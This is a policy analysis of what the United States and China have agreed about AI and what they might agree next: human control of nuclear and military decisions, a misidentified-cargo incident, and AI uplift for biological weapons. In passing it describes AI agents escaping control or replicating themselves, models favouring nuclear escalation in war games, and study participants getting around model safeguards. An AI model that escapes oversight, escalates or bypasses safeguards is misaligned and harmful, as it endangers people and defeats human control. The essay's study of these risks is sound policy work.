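# What the United States and China could agree on next about artificial intelligence

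## What the two governments have already agreed

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and their governments first held official talks about its dangers in 2024. In September 2026 they agreed to set up two standing arrangements. One is an official dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (the "AI Dialogue"), which Washington calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue. The other is a direct line for alerting each other to serious AI incidents (the "incident channel"). Neither limits what either country may build or do.

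Officials and outside experts in both countries have proposed next steps, several of which concern weapons and attacks. One would keep humans in charge of nuclear launches and other military decisions. Another deals with biological weapons, where the worry is uplift, or how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available tools. A third would bar AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, meaning the power, water, hospital, financial and communications systems that civilian life depends on.

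The remaining proposals concern the AI systems themselves. Researchers use "loss of control" to mean that a system is acting outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. This could happen, for example, through autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself to other computers and keeps running without human help. Some experts want the two countries to use shared methods to test for such behaviour in their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Others want each government to be required to warn the other when something goes wrong, or want both to declare red lines, which are behaviours or uses of AI that they will never allow.

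### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials met for their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement, and each government published its own account of the meeting. The Americans reported raising concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese reported objecting to American restrictions on their AI industry. In Lima that November, President Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

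AI returned to the leaders' agenda in May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed in principle to hold talks on it. On 4 September Reuters reported that officials were preparing AI safety talks for mid-September, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. These would be the first formal bilateral talks on AI since Trump's return to office, according to the summary in 华侨网's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话* (2026). Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning would not confirm the date and said only that the two sides were in communication about AI.

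The talks took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, alongside a round of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Bessent attended for the United States with the Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. The official Chinese report, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has only one sentence on AI, at the end. Bessent gave more detail. According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), he said that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November and that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency hotline. He said the aim was to reach a common view of major risks, such as AI agents that escape control. In a headline that the state broadcaster CCTV carried on 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry called the New York exchange the "first" dialogue on AI, which does not count the talks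 in Geneva.

Neither government was advocating restraint on AI going into September. A researcher had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, publicly accusing the industry of gambling with people's lives, and several heads of AI companies had called for stricter regulation. Trump dismissed the alarm as a "sick conspiracy" to help China catch up, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called it fearmongering meant to help the United States. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes both reactions and reports that the rhetoric had cooled by the time Xi arrived in Washington.

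Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. On 24 September, he told Trump at the White House that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". According to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), the meeting launched the AI Dialogue but left Taiwan and the contest over technology unresolved.

### The September texts side by side

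The White House then published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), online late on Friday night, and the Chinese government published its own version on Saturday. Each text has about three sentences on AI, and these match almost word for word, which suggests that negotiators had settled a common draft.

| | White House fact sheet | Chinese government's text |
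|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | the two countries "established" it | the two sides agree on "the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

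Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence" because he dislikes the word "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had announced an agreement between the two sides to use the new term, yet Beijing's text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is mostly cosmetic, but it could cause trouble. Outside the White House, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, so someone unfamiliar with Washington's usage could think that a channel for "SI incidents" excludes accidents involving today's models.

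The next exchange is set for "in November" in one text and "by November" in the other, which also allows an earlier date. The word "next" is in both texts, so both governments apparently counted New York as the start of the series.

Neither text defines an incident or lists participants, and these omissions matter more than either difference. Berkowitz pointed out at the time that nobody had explained which events would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Eight weeks later, the public record still did not show who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

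At the same summit, the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum is easy to confuse with the incident channel, but it covers military crises of any kind, whether or not they involve AI.

### What November was meant to bring

The fullest public sketch of an agenda on the Chinese side came from 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account close to CCTV. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* cited a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to move on to specifics in November. The article described at least three practical directions. The two sides could work out a common scale of AI risks, beginning with what counts as a "major" risk or a serious loss of control;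 settle the scope and procedure of incident reports; and place AI governance in a wider framework that gives more countries a say. The writer had also spoken with people from Track II, the unofficial talks between experts and former officials of both countries, and came away more optimistic than a few months before. The article was informed commentary, though, and Beijing never published it as an official agenda. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* records that when a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when the first session would be and whether senior officials would attend, Mao Ning referred him to "the competent department".

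Bessent gave the American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said that Trump and Xi's coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices on evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also mentioned the direct channel for serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports his warning that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, and that the countries' interests would not always coincide.

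Both agendas leave room to discuss dangerous models and incidents. Bessent's speech included testing before release, which the Chinese sketch does not directly address. China also wants to bring in other countries, which Bessent's speech did not directly address. Neither agenda includes a limit on what either side may develop.

Trump has been less enthusiastic than his Treasury secretary. When he agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen on 19 November, he told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition". The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of SI and would not allow it. Both remarks appear in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's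 digest. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

### Did the AI Dialogue meet?

By 5 December 2026, neither government had published a readout of a November session of the AI Dialogue or named anyone who attended one. The available material covers the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, which lasted about an hour. In the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The readout does not mention a session of the dialogue or the incident channel.

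The next day, back in the United States, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in major military actions, and he counted this among the trip's major achievements. The Reuters account of the interview, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention a dialogue session either, although Bessent had led the American side in New York and had good reason to mention one. On 24 November, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still wrote that the next dialogue was set for November.

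There is no public record of the technical conversation Bessent described on 10 November. Officials may have met on the margins of the summit without announcing it, or the session may have been delayed. The two governments may also regard the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, which would fit Bessent's statement in his speech that the Shenzhen meeting itself would advance the dialogue. The public evidence does not show which of these explanations is correct.

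Trump and Xi next expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, their fourth meeting of the year. The known business for that meeting is trade. They have yet to complete tariff cuts, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Neither government had announced an AI agreement for Miami by 5 December.

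In his article, Abiri argues that the natural next topic is what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system, because an incident channel only helps after something has gone wrong. This matters especially for open-weight models. Anyone can download and run their trained parameters, so the developer cannot withdraw them after an accident, even if the warning arrives quickly.

### Five forms an agreement can take

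Agreements between rival states differ in how much each side gives up and how much the other can check. We can sort them into five forms, from weakest to strongest, and illustrate each with the same example, the protection of power grids.

In a declaration, the two governments state a shared principle, such as that AI should never attack a power grid. A declaration doesn't require anyone to act differently, but critics can hold a government to its words, and lower-level officials can cite them as permission to negotiate. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin made such a declaration about nuclear war in Shenzhen. They reaffirmed that it "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date and made no arms-control commitments, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

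A communication channel requires slightly more, because each side must name an office that the other can reach at any hour. If an American company's AI agent escaped its control and entered a Chinese grid operator's computers, Washington could explain before Beijing mistook the intrusion for an attack. The usual comparison is the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963. Diplomats call such a step a confidence-building measure, meaning that it lowers the risk of misreading without limiting what a state may have.

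In the third form, a technical exchange, specialists begin to share knowledge. They might compare how each country tests whether a model can break into grid control software. This too builds confidence without limiting either country, but it carries a risk, because the other side can learn about a dangerous ability from a good test of it.

The fourth form is a mutual promise of restraint, the first in which a government gives up an option. Each side would promise not to use AI against the other's power grid, and would have only its own intelligence services to check whether the other was complying. In 1998 Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed that their countries would stop aiming nuclear missiles at each other, although neither country could verify where the other's missiles were aimed and either could have quickly re-aimed its own.

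A verified limit adds verification, a way for each party to check that the other is keeping the agreement. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and watched the missiles being destroyed. For the grid, the United States and China would need to agree on a way to establish that neither was preparing AI tools for such an attack, and it is far from obvious what an inspector would look at.

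The agreements are ordered by how strongly they commit the two governments, which can differ from how useful they are. A communication channel that someone answers in a crisis may prevent more harm than a promise that both sides quietly break.

On this scale the Lima statement is a declaration. The incident channel is the second form, although neither government has announced that it is open. The AI Dialogue would be the third if specialists compared their testing methods, as Bessent said he expected. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI, as he described it, sounds like the fourth, a promise of restraint. But no joint text has appeared, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Until one of them does, it is safer to class it as a declaration. The two countries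 have no verified limits on AI.

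## The case for extending human control over nuclear weapons

The most cautious proposal for a next step builds on something the leaders of both countries have already affirmed. According to the White House readout of their November 2024 meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* (2026) 

gives the Chinese wording as 维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, which matches almost word for word, and adds that the two countries would take a prudent and responsible attitude to military AI.

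Negotiators who start here can skip the argument over principle. They can also avoid discussing chips and trade, because neither country gains a commercial advantage from a computer that can launch missiles. An accidental nuclear war would ruin both countries. In the same CCTV programme, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton makes a similar argument about AI in general, recalling that Washington and Moscow cooperated to prevent nuclear war in the 1950s although they opposed each other on much else. The best-known agreements came later, after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but his point about shared interest holds.

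The weakness of the Lima statement is its narrowness. It covers one moment, the decision to use a nuclear weapon, and leaves out most of what leads up to it:

- Early warning: the satellites, radars and software that tell a government whether missiles are on their way.
- Targeting: the choice of what to hit, and the tracking of mobile launchers and submarines, which could make a country fear losing its weapons in a first strike.
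- Decision support: software that summarises a crisis for leaders and suggests responses.
- Conventional strikes on nuclear command systems. Some satellites and communication lines serve both ordinary and nuclear forces, so a country that loses them in a conventional war may think a nuclear attack is coming.

### How AI could shape a decision that a person still makes

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither it nor China has published a plan to let a computer give that order. The more realistic worry is that AI will influence so much of what the president sees that he adds little judgment of his own.

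Early-warning satellites detect the heat of rocket motors, and software has to separate missile launches from fires, reflections and space rockets. An AI model might do this better than older software, which is a serious argument for using one. But nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so developers would have to train the model on test launches and simulations, and it could fail in conditions they did not cover. Older systems also failed in unusual conditions. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on high clouds for five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles and partly because ground radar did not confirm it.

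The next step is threat assessment, in which analysts combine the warning with other evidence and estimate how likely an attack is. The estimate is easy to get wrong even with a very good warning system. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system almost never misses a real attack and raises a false alarm on only one day in 10,000, and that the true chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million. Over a million days there would be about a hundred false alarms and one real one, so a single alarm would mean only about a 1% chance of an attack.

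If a second system has the same error rate and its errors are independent of the first system's, both would raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. An alarm from both would then mean a real attack about 99 times in 100. But if one AI model interprets both sets of data, a single flaw can cause both false alarms. In the worst case, the second alarm adds no information and the chance of a real attack is still about 1%, even though the two alarms seem to the officer on duty to confirm each other.

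Software could then draft the options. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* quotes a journal paper in which Chinese military researchers propose an AI agent that learns from simulated battles. The agent would generate several ways a situation might develop, "for final human decision-making" in translation. The proposal is a research design for conventional battle, but it shows how a person can keep the final decision while a machine determines which possibilities he considers. If the software leaves out "wait for another radar pass", a leader under pressure may not think to ask for it.

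We also can't assume that a model's suggestions would be cautious. Insurance Thought Leadership's *AI Recommends Using Nuclear Weapons*, a trade commentary, reports that major AI models almost always resorted to nuclear weapons in war games. This is weak evidence about real crises because a model in a game faces no consequences, and the results may depend heavily on how the researchers set up the scenario. Still, it is a reason to test for a bias towards escalation in any model that drafts military options.

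Time pressure makes all of this worse. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, and one launched from a nearby submarine takes much less. After officers confirm the warning and set aside time to send an order, the president may have ten minutes or less to decide. AI could speed up the early steps and leave more time for thought, but commanders might instead plan to respond faster.

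The last step is deference to the computer. People tend to accept a computer's judgement when they are hurried and cannot easily check it, which psychologists call automation bias. In March 2003 the computer of an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had very little time and fired, killing both airmen. A human made the decision to fire, and the same would be true if a president ordered a nuclear launch because of a mistaken AI assessment. The United States would still have kept to the letter of the Lima statement.

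### What "human control" could mean

Military writers often distinguish between a human "in the loop", who must approve an action before it happens, and a human "on the loop", who watches an automatic system and can stop it. The Lima statement clearly requires at least a human in the loop for nuclear use, but it leaves open whether approval alone counts as human control.

On a narrow reading, human control means that a person gives the order. On a wide reading, the person must also be able to form a judgement of their own, which takes rather more:

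- They know which parts of the evidence came from an AI system.
- They can check the main claim against a source that does not depend on the same system.
- They have time to do so, and nothing launches automatically if they do not answer.
- They have the authority to refuse.

Petrov had most of these in 1983. His satellites had failed, but he could check them against radar and had enough standing to report a false alarm.

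Washington has already used language close to the wide reading of human control. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use. Because the promise covers "informing" decisions, it includes early warning and threat assessment. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year, but China and Russia did not join them.

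A shared definition is therefore the first proposed extension, and the others depend on it. The two governments could agree on a short text that lists the tasks in which a person must make an independent check, beginning with the judgement that an attack is under way. It is hard to decide how much the list should cover, because early-warning systems have relied on computers for decades and no human could look at every heat signal that a satellite records. Neither military could comply if "critical to informing" covered all software, but a definition that covered only the final briefing would add little to the Lima statement. The two sides might also settle on the narrow reading because it is easy, and then treat everything outside it as permitted.

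### The other proposed extensions

A second proposal is a ban on AI interference with nuclear command and control. Each government would promise not to use AI to break into, disrupt or deceive the systems the other uses to detect attacks and communicate with its nuclear forces. Such interference is dangerous because a government that suddenly loses contact with its missile crews has to consider that it may be about to lose the missiles too, and it may feel pressure to launch them before that happens. An AI agent increases the danger because it might enter a system its operators had not meant to touch.

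Military planners would object that a ban on using AI to interfere with nuclear command and warning systems takes away an option. Where one satellite carries both nuclear and conventional messages, a promise to leave it alone also protects the enemy's conventional forces. Intelligence agencies would object too, because they want to know what is happening inside these systems, but the victim cannot easily tell spying from preparation for an attack. It is hard to see why the ban should apply only to AI, since a human hacker who blinded an early-warning radar would cause the same panic. A ban on interference by any means would be simpler and safer, though it would require more restraint from both militaries.

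A third proposal is a joint statement on human control by the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty on the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). There is a precedent, because the five stated jointly in January 2022 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Including Russia matters because its arsenal is far larger than China's, and because the Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Perimeter, to make sure that it could retaliate even if a first strike killed its leaders. The statement would still leave out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, and the five governments would probably agree only on wording as brief as that agreed in Lima.

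The remaining proposal is for specialists from the two countries to tell each other how they test AI systems that support military decisions and to describe cases in which such systems went wrong, without revealing their designs. They could start with old cases, such as the false alarm of November 1979, when data from a test scenario showed up on live American warning screens as a full Soviet attack. Officers found the mistake by checking the raw sensor data. The specialists would learn more from recent failures, but describing those would also reveal weaknesses that an opponent could exploit.

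Officials have come closest to this last idea. According to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能"* (2026), Bessent planned to discuss his proposed exchange on model testing with Chinese officials in Shenzhen. He meant the AI industry's models, though, and extending the exchange to military systems would require both defence ministries to take part.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent's CNBC interview of 20 November is the main public source for what Trump and Xi agreed about military AI, and he described the agreement in three ways. AsiaOne quotes him as saying the two presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and he later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

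These descriptions differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would cover a supply schedule or a single drone strike, whereas "major" military actions, a term nobody has defined, might cover neither. The narrower version seems more plausible, because both navies have defensive guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, and a rule about every decision would forbid them.

The Shenzhen understanding is wider than the Lima one because it also covers conventional war, where militaries are more likely to use AI soon. But it is weaker because Bessent speaks of a human being "involved", while the leaders at Lima spoke of human "control". An officer who confirms a machine's recommendation without reading it would count as involved, even though the machine has in effect made the decision.

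No Chinese text confirms the understanding. Xinhua's English readout has only Xi's general sentence about keeping AI under human control. The agency's longer Chinese readout adds that Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for more cooperation, along with farm goods and energy, but it does not mention military decisions either. Xi had used similarly general language at the White House in September, when he called for humans to keep control of AI technology and for AI to serve human progress, according to Xinhua's Chinese account.

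Beijing may regard Xi's general sentence as covering military AI, or Bessent may have made a friendly conversation sound like a firmer commitment than it was. Either way, the understanding is harder to build on because Chinese officials cannot cite wording that their own government has not published. That wording could still appear in the action plan for "strategic stability" that, according to the Chinese readout, the two sides agreed to draw up. On the American side, Bessent runs the Treasury, and an instruction that binds military commanders would have to come from the president or the Pentagon.

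On the same day, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to a separate text that deals directly with nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four points. The first three concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum and the International Criminal Court. The fourth contains the sentence on nuclear war and promises a nuclear-risk dialogue, which is also meant to cover proliferation. The Chinese version matches the English.

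| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Three-country declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public source | each government's account | Bessent's interview | full joint text |
| Weapons covered | nuclear | any, if the action is "major" | nuclear |
| Commitment | humans control the decision to use them | a human is involved | a dialogue on reducing risks |
| AI | covered | covered | not mentioned |
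| Russia | no | no | yes |

The declaration is useful to this proposal because it promises a three-way dialogue on nuclear risk. China has long resisted nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that they should first reduce their own larger arsenals, and in July 2024 it suspended arms-control consultations with Washington over American arms sales to Taiwan. The dialogue would give officials a natural place to discuss AI in early warning, with Russia already taking part. Britain and France would not be included, so a statement by all five powers would need a separate negotiation. The declaration does not mention AI, so someone would also have to put it on the agenda.

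### The misidentified cargo ship

An incident during the American war with Iran is a test case for all these rules. In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report that circulated in the US military stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, two days before the AI talks in New York.

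Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which apparently made it look like the product of ordinary analysis. The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and stopped the operation.

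CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. One source said the episode "almost started a war", but that is a personal judgement, and we do not know how Beijing would have reacted to a boarding. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

CCTV told its Chinese audience a slightly different story, in which a military AI analysis system had a serious "hallucination" during a patrol on the high seas and mistook a merchant ship for a threat. That summary focuses on the machine, but the programme also quoted CNN's Zachary Cohen, who said that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo and that officers discovered the error on review. People were involved throughout, and this determines which rules would have helped. An analyst asked the question and sent out the answer, and commanders acted on it.

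The Lima statement would not have caught the error, because nobody was deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon. The Shenzhen understanding would not have caught it either. Boarding one ship may not count as a "major" military action, and even if it did, humans were involved at every stage. A ban on interfering with nuclear command systems would have been irrelevant, as would a joint statement by the five nuclear powers that only repeated Lima.

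A shared definition of human control could have caught the error, but only if it was read widely and applied to conventional operations. The commanders would then have known that a chatbot had identified the cargo, and somebody would have had to check the claim against the original intelligence before any aircraft took off. Officials did eventually make that check, and it worked, but it came late and no common rule guaranteed it. According to Schuler, CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the systems produce.

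Exchanges on testing and failures might have helped indirectly, if analysts had learned from earlier cases not to trust a chatbot with this kind of question. China could also have learned of the incident through these exchanges before CNN reported it. But the American military was unlikely to disclose it voluntarily, especially during a war.

This is the best argument for extending the Lima principle, and also a warning about how to do it. The error followed the same path as the imagined nuclear one. A machine misread the data, its conclusion took on an official form, and people began to act on it under pressure. A rule that only required a human somewhere in that sequence would have changed nothing. A modest but useful rule would require officers to label claims produced by AI and confirm them independently before using force. Each military could adopt it without waiting for the other, though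 there is pressure to rely more on AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force, with AI supporting decisions from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

### Do such pledges cost anything?

Sceptics argue that the two governments would give up nothing by promising not to let a computer start a nuclear war, since neither wants one to. Neither could catch the other breaking the promise, because satellites can't photograph software as they can missile silos, and an operator can change it in minutes. The 1998 agreement to stop aiming missiles at each other had the same defect. On this view, leaders like such pledges because they require no concessions, and may use them to avoid harder agreements.

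A state might want to automate its nuclear forces if it feared losing its leaders in a first strike. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for this reason, and a country with the same fear today might see AI as a way to guarantee retaliation. Promising human control would require such a country to give up that option. A country that feels secure gives up little by making the promise, and the promise is largely self-enforcing because a mistaken launch would bring retaliation on the country that made it. Neither side has to trust the other to benefit from keeping its own promise.

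A public pledge can also influence decisions inside a government. When a contractor offers software that would shorten the path from warning to launch, an official who opposes it can point to what the president has affirmed. Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens. A pledge works best for this purpose when its wording is specific, and the Lima wording is so general that the contractor could also claim to comply with it.

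The objection that compliance can't be checked is right about most of these proposals. No inspector could easily establish how much an American or Chinese officer relies on a machine. The objection applies most strongly to the ban on interference, because both militaries would have to give up a valuable option and so would have a motive to cheat, and intrusions could go undetected and therefore unpunished. But a promise that can't be checked does less harm when neither side weakens its defenses in response, and neither country would dismantle any part of its deterrent because of the Lima statement.

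Exchanges on testing and failures avoid much of the problem, since each side can see whether the other attends and shares anything useful. They also require each side to admit failures, which is embarrassing. The cargo ship would be an obvious first case, now that CNN has made it public. American officers could explain how the false report got so far and what they have changed since, then ask their Chinese counterparts for a case of their own.

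## The case for cooperation against AI-enabled biological weapons

People who would rather start with biology want the two governments to act together against someone else, whereas the nuclear proposals ask them to restrain their own armed forces. Their typical case is a terrorist group that releases a virus engineered to spread easily. Such a virus could reach both countries within weeks, as the one that causes COVID-19 did, and nobody could confine it to one of them. A gap in either country's safeguards therefore endangers people in both. Security rarely works this way. In cyberspace, for example, each country's spies benefit when the other's defences are poor.

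On the day Trump and Xi met at the White House, Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, wrote in *Trump-Xi Summit* that the meeting was a possible opening for leadership on AI and biological weapons. *From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings interview with R. David Edelman, treats biological risk as one of the concerns the two countries share. Edelman has taken part in Track II talks on AI and national security for seven years.

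The argument is much weaker for weapons that governments develop themselves. A state might hope to vaccinate its own soldiers first, and it has reason to hide its work. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans such weapons but has no inspectors. Most of the new proposals deal with terrorists and other third parties, although the mistrust between Washington and Beijing is mostly about each other's state laboratories.

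### How AI could add to the danger

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which learn mainly from text. These models can help people with little laboratory experience understand technical papers, plan work and find out why an experiment failed. Even without secret information, they could increase the number of people able to make known pathogens, because they partly replace the expert a novice would otherwise need.

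Biological design tools learn from DNA or protein sequences to predict what a change to a molecule would do, or to propose new molecules. They are most useful to an expert who has a laboratory and knows what to ask for. The worry is that such a person could make something worse than any natural pathogen. The same abilities also bring benefits. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes how researchers used protein models during the pandemic to predict which forms of the virus would escape immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines. Predictions about immune escape would also be useful to an attacker. AI agents may also narrow the gap between novices and experts, since an agent can run a design tool for a user who could not run it alone.

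### Do language models help novices?

Models passed written tests of expertise early. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices can use the biological knowledge in language models. It compared novices who had several models with novices who had only the internet. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, and 47 people with technical training did longer programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, and they outscored experts on three of the four question sets with expert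 scores. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so a more practised user could probably get more help. But every task was done on a computer, so the study did not test laboratory skills such as keeping cells alive.

The best evidence from a real laboratory is less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to work through harmless exercises that resemble the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. It gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to leading models without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had the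 internet alone. Four people with models completed the core sequence of exercises (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though a gap of that size could be chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial had so few successes that it could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core sequence. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling). People with models also got further on most tasks, even when they did not finish.

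Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict this result, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records. The forecasts averaged a 27% success rate with models and 12% without, so the respondents overestimated both how often novices would succeed and how much the models would help them.

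The trial may be weaker evidence than many readers thought for a barrier of tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain only through practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, used the participants' chats and notebooks to examine one planning step that needs only a computer. The original study counted 56 participants with models as having passed this step. Only 12 of them later succeeded at the bench, which made hands-on skill look like the obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 had started with a workable plan, often because the model had given the others bad advice. Among participants with a workable plan, the success rate at the bench could therefore have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%.

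The 29 may have been more careful to begin with, so better advice might not have brought the others up to 41%. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. Scientists at the nonprofit SecureBio go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), arguing that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Although the trial is good evidence about the models of mid-2025, it is rather poor evidence about today's.

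### What companies and governments concluded in 2026

Anthropic sorts its models by two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, places its Claude Mythos 5.1 model above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". In June, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the earlier Mythos 5, but added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

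OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did poorly on a related test. According to the company's account, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), two experts in pandemic science asked the model, without safeguards, for ideas for new biological threats. They found that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" creatively. They deliberately asked short, open questions, as an attacker without special knowledge might, so the model might still help an expert more.

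Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, warned on 13 October that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. The government's AI Security Institute found that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a complete plasmid, a small ring of DNA that geneticists use as a basic tool, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

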